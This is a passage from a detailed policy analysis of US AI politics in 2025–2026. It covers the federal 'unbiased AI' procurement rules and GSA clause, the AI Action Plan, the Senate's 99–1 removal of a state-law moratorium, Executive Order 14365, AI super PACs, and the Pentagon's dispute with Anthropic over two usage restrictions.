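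A specialist in algorithmic fairness would reject the answer too, because it could lead a hospital to miss the disease in Black patients. To be both accurate and fair, the answer would need to give the difference in risk, explain that it comes from ancestry, and add that people of any race can have the disease.

The policy behind the nurse's answer is an attempt at bias correction. Developers also use content moderation, which limits abusive or other unwanted material, and catastrophic-risk safeguards, which limit help with weapons and major cyberattacks. The table shows how an official would probably judge each. Trump's example about images of white people suggests that a refusal breaks the neutrality principle when the model treats groups unequally.

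| Safeguard | Request | Model's response | Truth-seeking | Ideological neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias correction | Does race affect the risk of sickle cell disease? | Declines to compare races | Fails, because it withholds a relevant fact | Depends on whether the policy is ideological and whether users can see it |
| Content moderation | Write a joke demeaning Black patients | Refuses | Hardly applies, because the user wants no facts | Passes if the model also refuses such jokes about other groups |
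| Catastrophic-risk safeguard | How could I make this virus spread more easily? | Refuses and says so | Probably passes, because an open refusal is not a false answer | Passes, because the refusal favors no party or ideology |

Developers can largely separate these safeguards. To test for bias, they compare a model's answers to pairs of questions that differ only in race, sex or party. Content moderators test with collections of abusive requests. Tests for biological risk need specialists who can tell whether an answer would help someone build a weapon. A developer may also run a classifier, a separate program that blocks requests and answers about weapons, and can keep it while rewriting its policy on race.

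But much of the training is the same for policies on race, abuse and viruses. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer shows it examples of good answers. People or another model then score its new answers against written policies, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Policies on all three topics can guide the same scoring, and training on them changes the same weights. A system prompt can also contain instructions on all three.

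Because of this overlap, changing one safeguard may affect another. Raghavan described two faults in Gemini, a correction applied too widely and too much caution in general. A developer that hurried to train out anything an official might call ideological could presumably cause the opposite problem, a model that was also less careful about viruses. The developer would have to repeat its safety tests after such a change.

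### From two principles to a contract clause

The Office of Management and Budget issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on December 11, 2025, three weeks late. The guidance repeats both of the order's principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI" and does not mention DEI anywhere else. In July, a senior official had told reporters that DEI was the "main" target, according to FedScoop's *Trump AI action plan details race with China*. The instructions to contracting staff were therefore more neutral than the order they implemented.

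The guidance depends mostly on paperwork. When an agency buys an LLM, it must ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, its data or the wider system, of the kind developers call a "card"
- instructions for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

Large developers already publish most of this. An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the model, can ask about system prompts, training that affects factual accuracy, and the kinds of output that moderation and safety filters restrict. It can also ask what a developer changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which would include American states and the European Union.

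An agency can ask a vendor for the results of its bias tests, such as paired questions on political topics, and how it uses red-teaming to catch biased output, but OMB did not set a minimum score for models. A company that had stopped testing for bias would have little to submit. Bias therefore remained a subject for testing, as it had in NIST's revised research agreement.

The guidance excludes national security systems, though OMB encouraged agencies to apply it to them where they could. Agencies need only apply it to tools that generate images or voices "where practicable". Models under a free, open-source license are exempt from the contract terms, but agencies should check them before use. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to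 its own buyers in May.

The bigger dispute in 2026 was over a contract clause proposed by the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many agencies use. The March draft called for vendors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles, the law firm Wilson Sonsini reported. The June draft dropped that qualifier, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, so vendors would have had to ensure compliance.

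Companies objected that nobody could promise this. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI and others, argued that language models produce probable answers and cannot be perfectly accurate, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of American press reports. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a coalition of contractors, which wrote that firms reselling someone else's model cannot "guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, a data company with large government contracts, asked GSA to withdraw the rule, which it considered contrary to the Trump administration's priorities.

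GSA largely backed down in its final clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" is mostly gone, along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Vendors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that answers factual questions accurately and admits uncertainty. If GSA ends an order because the vendor broke the terms, the vendor owes at most 25% of the order's value in decommissioning costs.

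The government gained discretion in other respects. It can run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", which GSA did not define, and it can suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. The clause, which grew out of the "woke AI" order, also requires vendors to report within seven days any material change that weakens a model's "safety guardrails".

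The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, and GSA planned to add it to its main purchasing schedule in November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Formal rulemaking is still to come. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on October 20 the Pentagon sent its buyers template language for enforcing the principles and reminded them that compliance is mandatory. Neither source mentions a vendor that has lost a contract for breaking the principles, but the new clause has been in effect only a short time.

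### Who decides what counts as ideology

The case for the order is that taxpayers should not have to buy slanted tools. An agency's chatbot speaks for the agency when it answers a citizen, so officials have good reason to care what it says. They already specify the accuracy of the maps and medical devices they buy. Trump's conditions also leave companies free to sell any model to everyone else.

Supporters have some evidence of slant. A Washington Post test of about 29 sensitive issues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on almost all of them, according to 商傳媒. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning answers 43% of the time, presented both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only a right-leaning answer. These figures do not establish whether the developers intended the slant. They also combine questions of value with questions of fact, on which an evenly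 split answer would be less truthful if the evidence favored one side. Still, a conservative official would have reason to ask vendors for an explanation.

The case against the order is that it gives officials leverage over what models tell people. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan* noted that Trump gave little detail on how agencies would judge neutrality, and predicted resistance from digital rights groups, which had long argued that the federal government should not police speech online. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, one such group, told Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, that she wanted agencies to test models for bias. But she worried that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people", and that an agency could use the label to exclude a vendor whose answers it disliked.

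The order gives some grounds for concern. DEI is the only "dogma" it names, so a vendor can easily guess which answers might cause trouble. The vendor might change those answers without any official asking, and the public would never see a dispute. A later president could also keep the "dogma" clause and apply it to a different set of ideas.

Republicans had raised much the same objection to Biden's order, which recommended safeguards against "misleading" output. If letting the government define "misleading" invites censorship, so does letting it define "ideological". Trump's order also has more force because it uses contract terms and financial penalties. Its defenders can answer that a vendor may disclose its judgments instead of changing them, and that the truth-seeking principle protects accurate answers regardless of which party they embarrass. That protection is strongest where the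 facts are clear, as with sickle cell disease, and weakest on the disputed questions where officials would be most tempted to interfere.

The Supreme Court's closest First Amendment decisions concern people and platforms, not language models. Supporters of the order can cite *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Court let the government fund family planning services on condition that the funded projects did not counsel women about abortion. By that reasoning, the government can decide what a service it pays for includes. Critics can cite *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had required groups that took federal money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, and the Court struck down the requirement because it reached beyond the funded program.

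Critics can also cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Court reasoned that a state may not make a private platform change its selection of posts just to improve political balance. A developer's choices about how a model answers resemble that selection. Defenders can reply that the states in that case were regulating private websites, while Trump was setting terms for federal purchases.

Much then depends on whether a vendor can comply by changing only the version it sells to the government. OMB's guidance suggests it can, since it covers models that an agency buys and lists customizable instructions among the controls a vendor can offer. But the order requires developers to have built the model in accordance with the principles, and GSA's clause covers how they "train" it. Training a separate leading model for federal customers would be very expensive, so changes made in training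 would probably affect everyone who used the product. If so, the condition would start to resemble the one the Court rejected in 2013.

GSA's final clause reduced the danger but did not remove it. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to the principles, which she thought reflected "how unworkable this requirement is". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Will that an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor", but that the shorter text left less room for "political weaponization". That seems right, although the government's new power to suspend a model at any time increases the risk.

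### The Action Plan of the same day

Trump's advisers told NIST in the AI Action Plan, excerpted by CNAS, to remove all mention of climate change, DEI and misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST had written the framework through public drafts, comments and workshops, according to Biometric Update's *White House AI Action Plan charts high-stakes path to global dominance*. Deleting the three subjects would remove them from the guide that many organizations use to decide which risks to check, though it would not change what is legal, because the framework is voluntary.

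The parties had been fighting over misinformation, DEI and climate before ChatGPT existed. Republicans associated work on misinformation with censorship and DEI with unequal treatment. Climate had less to do with what models say. The AI Action Plan rejected "radical climate dogma" in a passage about building data centers and their power supply, so the concern may have been mainly that it obstructed construction. Withers noted that a model asked about future weather trends will still need some understanding of climate science. An agency that follows the truth-seeking principle would have to accept that.

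The plan also directed CAISI to test Chinese models for agreement with "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The test is reasonable, and another CNAS researcher, Michael Depp, called it "a great first step". But by ordering it, the administration also acknowledged that a government can shape what a model tells its users, which is the critics' concern about Trump's procurement order.

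The plan also proposed new research on technical safety. It acknowledged that developers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output" and called for a program, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), keeping AI systems under control, and making them robust against attack. It justified this research on practical grounds, because the armed forces cannot rely on a system whose behavior they cannot predict. People worried about losing control of AI would want much the same research.

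Other proposals covered dangers that Biden's order had addressed. CAISI would work with developers to test whether leading models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. NIST would help prepare emergency teams for AI failures. The White House page for *America's AI Action Plan* also lists a section called "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem".

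The biosecurity proposal was the strictest. It would require every institution that receives federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen both the order and the customer. Biden had also used research funding to require screening, but Trump's plan asked for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Suppliers would also share data, so that a customer rejected by one could not simply go to another. The administration usually described regulation as a barrier, but here it asked for a mandatory safety rule and presented it as an investment in biosecurity.

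These were recommendations that agencies still needed money and staff to carry out, but groups that wanted more oversight welcomed them. The Institute for Law & AI said that the government's ability to guard against such risks "should be a bipartisan priority". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven key features of Trump's AI plan* found that many of the provisions were part of an emerging consensus between the parties, but warned that two others could deepen their divisions. The demand for "objective" models might alienate Democrats worried about misinformation and bias, and the proposal to limit federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws might alienate Republicans who valued their states' autonomy.

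## The Republican revolt against a ban on state AI laws

The AI Action Plan's proposal to limit funding for states with "onerous" AI laws was a milder form of an idea that the Senate had rejected three weeks earlier. Early on July 1, 2025, senators voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. Republicans had enough seats to keep the ban without Democratic votes, but some turned against it, including allies of Trump who had no sympathy for Biden's AI policy.

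### A ban inside a budget bill

House Republicans put the ban, usually called the moratorium, into the One Big Beautiful Bill, a tax and spending bill that the Senate could pass by simple majority under a process called reconciliation. The moratorium was an unusual kind of preemption (the overriding of state law by federal law) because it would have blocked most state AI rules without replacing them with federal ones.

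Few people noticed the moratorium before the House passed the bill in May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican and then a prominent Trump supporter, admitted that she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it. She wrote that she would have voted no because it was "a violation of state rights", according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. A no vote from her would have been enough to defeat the bill.

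Senate rules keep provisions with no real effect on the budget out of reconciliation bills, so the ban needed a link to the budget. In June, Ted Cruz, by then chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, tied a ten-year pause to $500 million in new funding for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The program helps states extend internet service. A state could in theory refuse the money and keep its laws. But some Republicans objected that the plan put popular internet grants at risk, Axios (2025) reported.

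Inside Privacy noted that by late June the opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, wrote the governors' letter to congressional leaders. The governors endorsed the budget bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but would not support a provision "that takes away states' powers to protect our citizens".

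Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was among the Republican senators who held out. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise. It cut the pause to five years and let states keep regulating child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and deceptive practices, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Blackburn withdrew about a day later, after Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and the host of a popular right-wing podcast, and others contacted her office in outrage. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes her explanation that the provision could let "Big Tech" continue to "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

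Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who had worked with her on the AI Safety Institute bill a year earlier, then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate had taken at least 45 votes on the budget bill in an all-night session, and theirs was the only amendment that had passed. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, cast the one vote against it. Hours later the Senate approved the rest of the bill 51–50, with Vance breaking the tie, as MeriTalk reported.

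The 99–1 result exaggerates the size of the revolt. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium after acknowledging that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan advocacy group, told Woolf that everyone had realized "the votes weren't there". With 53 Republican senators and no help from Democrats, four defections were enough to defeat the moratorium, and Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had already rebelled. Nobody knows how many of the other Republicans would have voted to keep it if they had thought it could pass.

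### What the Republican opponents said

Child protection came up most often. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped pass a law protecting children from harmful uses of AI. The Texas legislature meets only every other year, so if Congress had blocked the law, legislators could not have responded until 2027. Paxton, who had spent more than 20 years as a teacher and school counselor, wanted Texas to stay a place of "light touch regulation" but thought it important that "we don't beta-test on our kids".

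Greene and the governors appealed to states' rights, an argument that would apply to a federal ban on any kind of state law. The Markup (2025) reported that others worried about jobs and deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people).

Bannon distrusted the companies, telling the Wall Street Journal, "You just can't let these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade". Blackburn's mention of "conservatives" recalled the old complaint that technology companies suppress right-wing speech. Other Republicans had cited that complaint to oppose AI regulation, but she cited it to defend state regulation. Microsoft and Meta were asking for fewer rules, and the moratorium was a top priority for both, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Their position fit poorly with Vance's warning in Paris that dominant companies ask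 for safety rules to protect themselves.

Some conservatives had religious objections. A group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House in May 2025, asking it to ensure that AI development was "accelerating responsibly". Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, traced evangelical unease to the belief that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who appears on Bannon's podcast, called trying to create something greater than the human mind one of "the most blasphemous endeavors" possible. His reasons are theological, but the same project worries researchers who fear losing control of a superhuman system.

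Woolf used "AI safety" in his headline, but nobody he quotes uses the phrase. In the press quotations from 2025, Republican critics of preemption used the word "safety" twice, both times about children. Blackburn named the Kids Online Safety Act, which she wanted Congress to pass before it blocked any state laws, and Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies spoke of the "child-safety movement". Otherwise they talked about guardrails, rights and protecting people. Reporters chose these quotations, and a search of every speech would surely find more uses. Still, the pattern fits the first of the four partisan triggers, how people define the problem. A Republican who would have hesitated to defend "AI safety" could defend children, or a state such as Texas, without sounding like a Democrat.

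### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption argued that a developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so if 50 states write different rules, it must meet all of them. The strictest state then in effect sets the rule for the others. They said the cost falls hardest on small firms, as Vance had argued in Paris about European rules. Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in the summer of 2025, with nearly 1,000 more proposals pending. Another argument for preemption is constitutional, since the power to regulate commerce between the states belongs to Congress and a law in one state can govern a model built in another.

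They also argued that if compliance slowed American developers, Chinese developers might catch up and sell their systems to the world. Speaking to Weigel (2025) for *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Josh Vlasto, the spokesman for an industry political group, accepted that AI raised questions about children, privacy and jobs, but asked whether Americans would rather have their own country or China control how the technology developed. That same week, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, warned that a reversal in AI investment could cause a recession.

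The single-market argument is the strongest, and some opponents of the moratorium accepted it. Cantwell wanted "a new federal framework" on AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Blackburn was willing to override state laws once Congress had passed its own protections. Both objected to a ban that took effect before national rules, which might come later or never. A supporter could answer that the pause would have given Congress time to write those rules, but it would also have removed much of the pressure to write them.

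The argument about China depends on how much state laws slow the leading developers. Requiring tests before release might delay a new model. But the laws Cantwell cited as worth keeping, on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, have little effect on how quickly a company can train its next model.

Cruz also tried to make the dispute partisan. When his compromise failed, he blamed China, California's Democratic governor, a teachers' union leader, and "radical left-wing groups" that wanted to use "blue state regulations to mandate woke AI". Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* noted that he did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed him. In 2024, Cruz had used the issue of equity to turn Republicans against parts of the AI Safety Institute bill. Making the ban a partisan issue was harder because it would also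 have overridden laws written by Republicans.

### Executive Order 14365

By November 2025, Republican leaders were looking for another way to pass preemption, including through the annual defense bill, and the party was again openly split. Greene repeated that states "must retain the right to regulate and make laws on AI". Congress did not act, and on December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

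Trump called for "a minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones". He could not repeal state laws by executive order, so he told his administration to put pressure on the states in other ways:

- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- **A list.** The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to identify "onerous" state laws.
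- **Money.** States on that list would lose access to the part of their remaining broadband money that does not pay for building networks, as far as federal law allowed. Agencies would also consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
- **Federal rules.** The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting standard for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission would explain when a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices.
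- **Legislation.** Trump's advisers would draft a preemption law for Congress.

Under the order, the draft law was not to override state protections for children, which had been the main concern of Republican opponents in July. The word "safety" appears in the order only in this exception. The exception covers the proposed legislation but does not limit the task force's lawsuits, although the White House said it would not target state laws that protected children and consumers.

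Trump named only one state law, Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, which was the type of AI law that Republicans liked least. The act requires companies that make or use software for decisions on matters such as mortgages, university admissions and hiring to disclose information and guard against discrimination. Trump argued that it might force models to give false results. But the Commerce Department's list also had to cover laws that unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose or report information. These could include laws on catastrophic risk, such as those in California and New York, which make developers of the largest models write down how they will prevent a disaster.

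### The order in the courts, the states and Congress

Musk's company xAI sued over the Colorado law on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The law firm Proskauer thought this was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the December order. The Justice Department objected in particular to an exception for algorithms meant to increase "diversity" or "redress historic discrimination". Harmeet Dhillon, an assistant attorney general, accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", according to MLex's *US DOJ joins xAI lawsuit challenging Colorado AI law* (2026).

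The department argued that the law violates the Equal Protection Clause by compelling discrimination by race, sex and religion, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. A victory on that ground would weaken state laws against algorithmic bias. But it would not establish that a patchwork of state rules is unconstitutional, and it would do little to help the government against a law on chatbots or catastrophic risk. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block.

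Six months after the order, the White House had given no sign of withholding money from any state or suing one over its AI laws, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The AP apparently did not count the Colorado case, which a company had started. State legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the year before, some of them sponsored by Republicans. Both Republican-led and Democratic-led states restricted how chatbots may interact with children. In Illinois, a bill that would make developers of the largest models hire independent auditors to check their safety policies passed almost unanimously. Its sponsor, the Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, was not worried about Trump's threat and told the AP that people in Illinois are "pretty independent".

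State legislators had, however, retreated from broader bills, including attempts to hold developers responsible for bias. Governors had stopped several of these bills because they considered them too hard on the industry, so Trump's order was at most one cause of the retreat. The surviving bills were narrower and often dealt with children or catastrophes, issues on which Republicans were easier to persuade.

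In March 2026 the administration sent Congress a legislative framework that combined preemption of state AI laws with protections for children, copyright and free speech. In June, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had led the 2024 House task force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Earlier proposals had called for a pause of ten years, then five, but leading members of both parties still severely criticized the shorter one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

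By late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers of Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state AI laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

### The super PACs

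The industry had meanwhile turned to elections. In August 2025, less than two months after the moratorium failed, technology investors and executives launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with about $100 million. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns if it does not coordinate with candidates. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The group wanted light regulation and a single national standard. Meta funded its own super PACs, including some for state politics.

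A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months later to support candidates who favored stronger safeguards. Its architect was Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network. Anthropic did not allow its own donations to be spent on elections, as Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Each network had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so donors on both sides evidently thought they could find allies in either party.

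Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a Democratic New York state legislator running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on catastrophic risks from large models. KERA News (2026) reported that an early advertisement argued such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". The industry had made the same argument in the fight over the moratorium. Vlasto portrayed Bores as a tool of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members worry about AI catastrophe. Bores replied that his opponents were "searching for a boogeyman".

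Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. He finished second in the June 2026 primary, a result Carson called a "tactical defeat" in The Information. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, he told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", according to Fortune (2026).

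Both networks spent much less in the general election. The table shows the competitive races with substantial AI money, using figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). The Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger rules. The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, ran advertisements promoting AI and warning against regulation by left-wing Democrats.

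| Race, November 2026 | AI-related spending, including primaries | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-center group | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Michigan, Senate | About $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from the Alliance for a Better Future | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), from Public First | Ricketts (R) |
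| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), from Public First | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D), from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer (R), from Public First | Moskowitz (D) |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R), from Leading the Future | Sam Forstag (D), after Flint conceded |
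| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her, from the Guardrails Alliance | Don Davis (D) |

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), but its own candidates lost in Alabama and Florida. Democrats won every race in the table except Nebraska's, regardless of which side the AI money supported. It was a very good year for Democrats, so we cannot use these races to separate the effect of AI from that of everything else voters disliked about the party in power.

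In South Carolina, at least, the money gave Andrews something to campaign against, and she called her opponent "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. The industry had probably seen the danger by then, since Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Voters' anger was largely about data centers and jobs, so these results are weak evidence of support for testing advanced models.

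### Populists and the technology industry

Woolf describes two wings of Trump's coalition. One consists of Silicon Valley figures such as Musk, Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel, with Cruz among their allies in Congress. The other is the nationalist base, represented by Bannon, Greene and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. The two wings had fought before Trump took office, when the activist Laura Loomer attacked his choice of Sriram Krishnan as an AI adviser, and again over visas for skilled foreign workers. The moratorium gave two groups that already distrusted each other another reason to fight, which may be why opposition grew so quickly once people noticed it.

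Toscano told Weigel that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser, Sacks, represented an industry with interests "fundamentally misaligned with the base". Toscano urged Trump to listen to religious Americans, workers and parents. The ban's opponents wanted different things. Paxton wanted light regulation with protections for children, the ministers wanted AI to advance responsibly, and Allen objected to AI development altogether. They could all oppose a ban on state laws because it would have stopped states from adopting any of the policies they wanted.

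The populists also had more influence in Congress than in the White House. A few Republicans could stop the moratorium in a narrowly divided Senate, but they had no vote on an executive order. Cruz and Sacks were beside Trump when he held up his signed order in the Oval Office that December.

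## The administration's quarrel with Anthropic

On October 14, 2025, before Trump issued his order against state AI laws, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for the surge in state regulation. Regulatory capture happens when companies bend rules to their own advantage. In Paris, Vance had made a similar argument about incumbents without naming Anthropic. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who had compared AI to a mysterious creature and admitted that he was afraid.

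Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later. He listed policies on which the company and Trump agreed, including much of the AI Action Plan, and wrote that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics". He answered the charge by citing SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risk, which Anthropic had supported. Most of its duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so few startups would have to meet them. Amodei added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that it had no reason to hurt them.

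This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to burden startups, but safety rules could still help Anthropic against rivals of its own size, because it had already paid for much of the work the rules require. Outsiders cannot determine the company's motives. But anyone who attributes its safety positions to commercial advantage also has to explain why, four months later, it risked its government business to keep two restrictions in a contract.

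### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

"Doomer" is a hostile label for people who warn that advanced AI could cause catastrophe. Sacks has blamed these warnings on what he calls a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a well-funded network that includes some former Biden staff, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). The phrase recalls Eisenhower's warning about a military-industrial complex and implies that people keep raising the alarm because they are paid to.

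Many of the ties are real and public. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who funds research on AI risk, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. The next year Sam Bankman-Fried, then the best-known donor in effective altruism, put about $500 million from his cryptocurrency businesses into the company. He later went to prison for fraud, and the administrators of his bankrupt exchange sold the stake. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company in 2025. Karnofsky once led Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk. Anthropic also hired Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council.

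These ties show that the people involved share friends, funders and former employers, but not that anyone coordinates the warnings or that the people who give them are insincere. It is fair to criticize Kelly's move, since her institute had an agreement to test Anthropic's models. But people on the other side of this argument also move between government and industry. Sacks came to the White House from venture capital, and technology investors finance the super PAC Leading the Future.

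### Two uses Anthropic would not permit

The national security agencies were satisfied customers of Anthropic until 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, reconstructs the relationship from emails, internal memos and sworn declarations. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the month of the "woke AI" order, the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

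Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These prohibitions were only contractual promises, and Anthropic could neither enforce them by technical means nor see how the military used the model.

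In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all of its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts from December until March in emails that Lin found consistently respectful. In a January 9 memo, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "any lawful use" a required term in all of the department's AI contracts.

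Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Biden had used the same law to make companies report on their models, which Republicans had treated as overreach, and Hegseth was threatening a far more intrusive use. His two threats also conflicted, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

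Amodei refused on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### The case for each side

The government's argument starts with who should set limits on the military. Voters elect the president who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts limit what soldiers and intelligence officers may do. If Anthropic's unelected executives can add their own limits, a private company gains a say over military policy that the public cannot take away. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made the point more calmly. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to a "mission-critical" vendor that "reserves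 control over lawful military uses of its technology".

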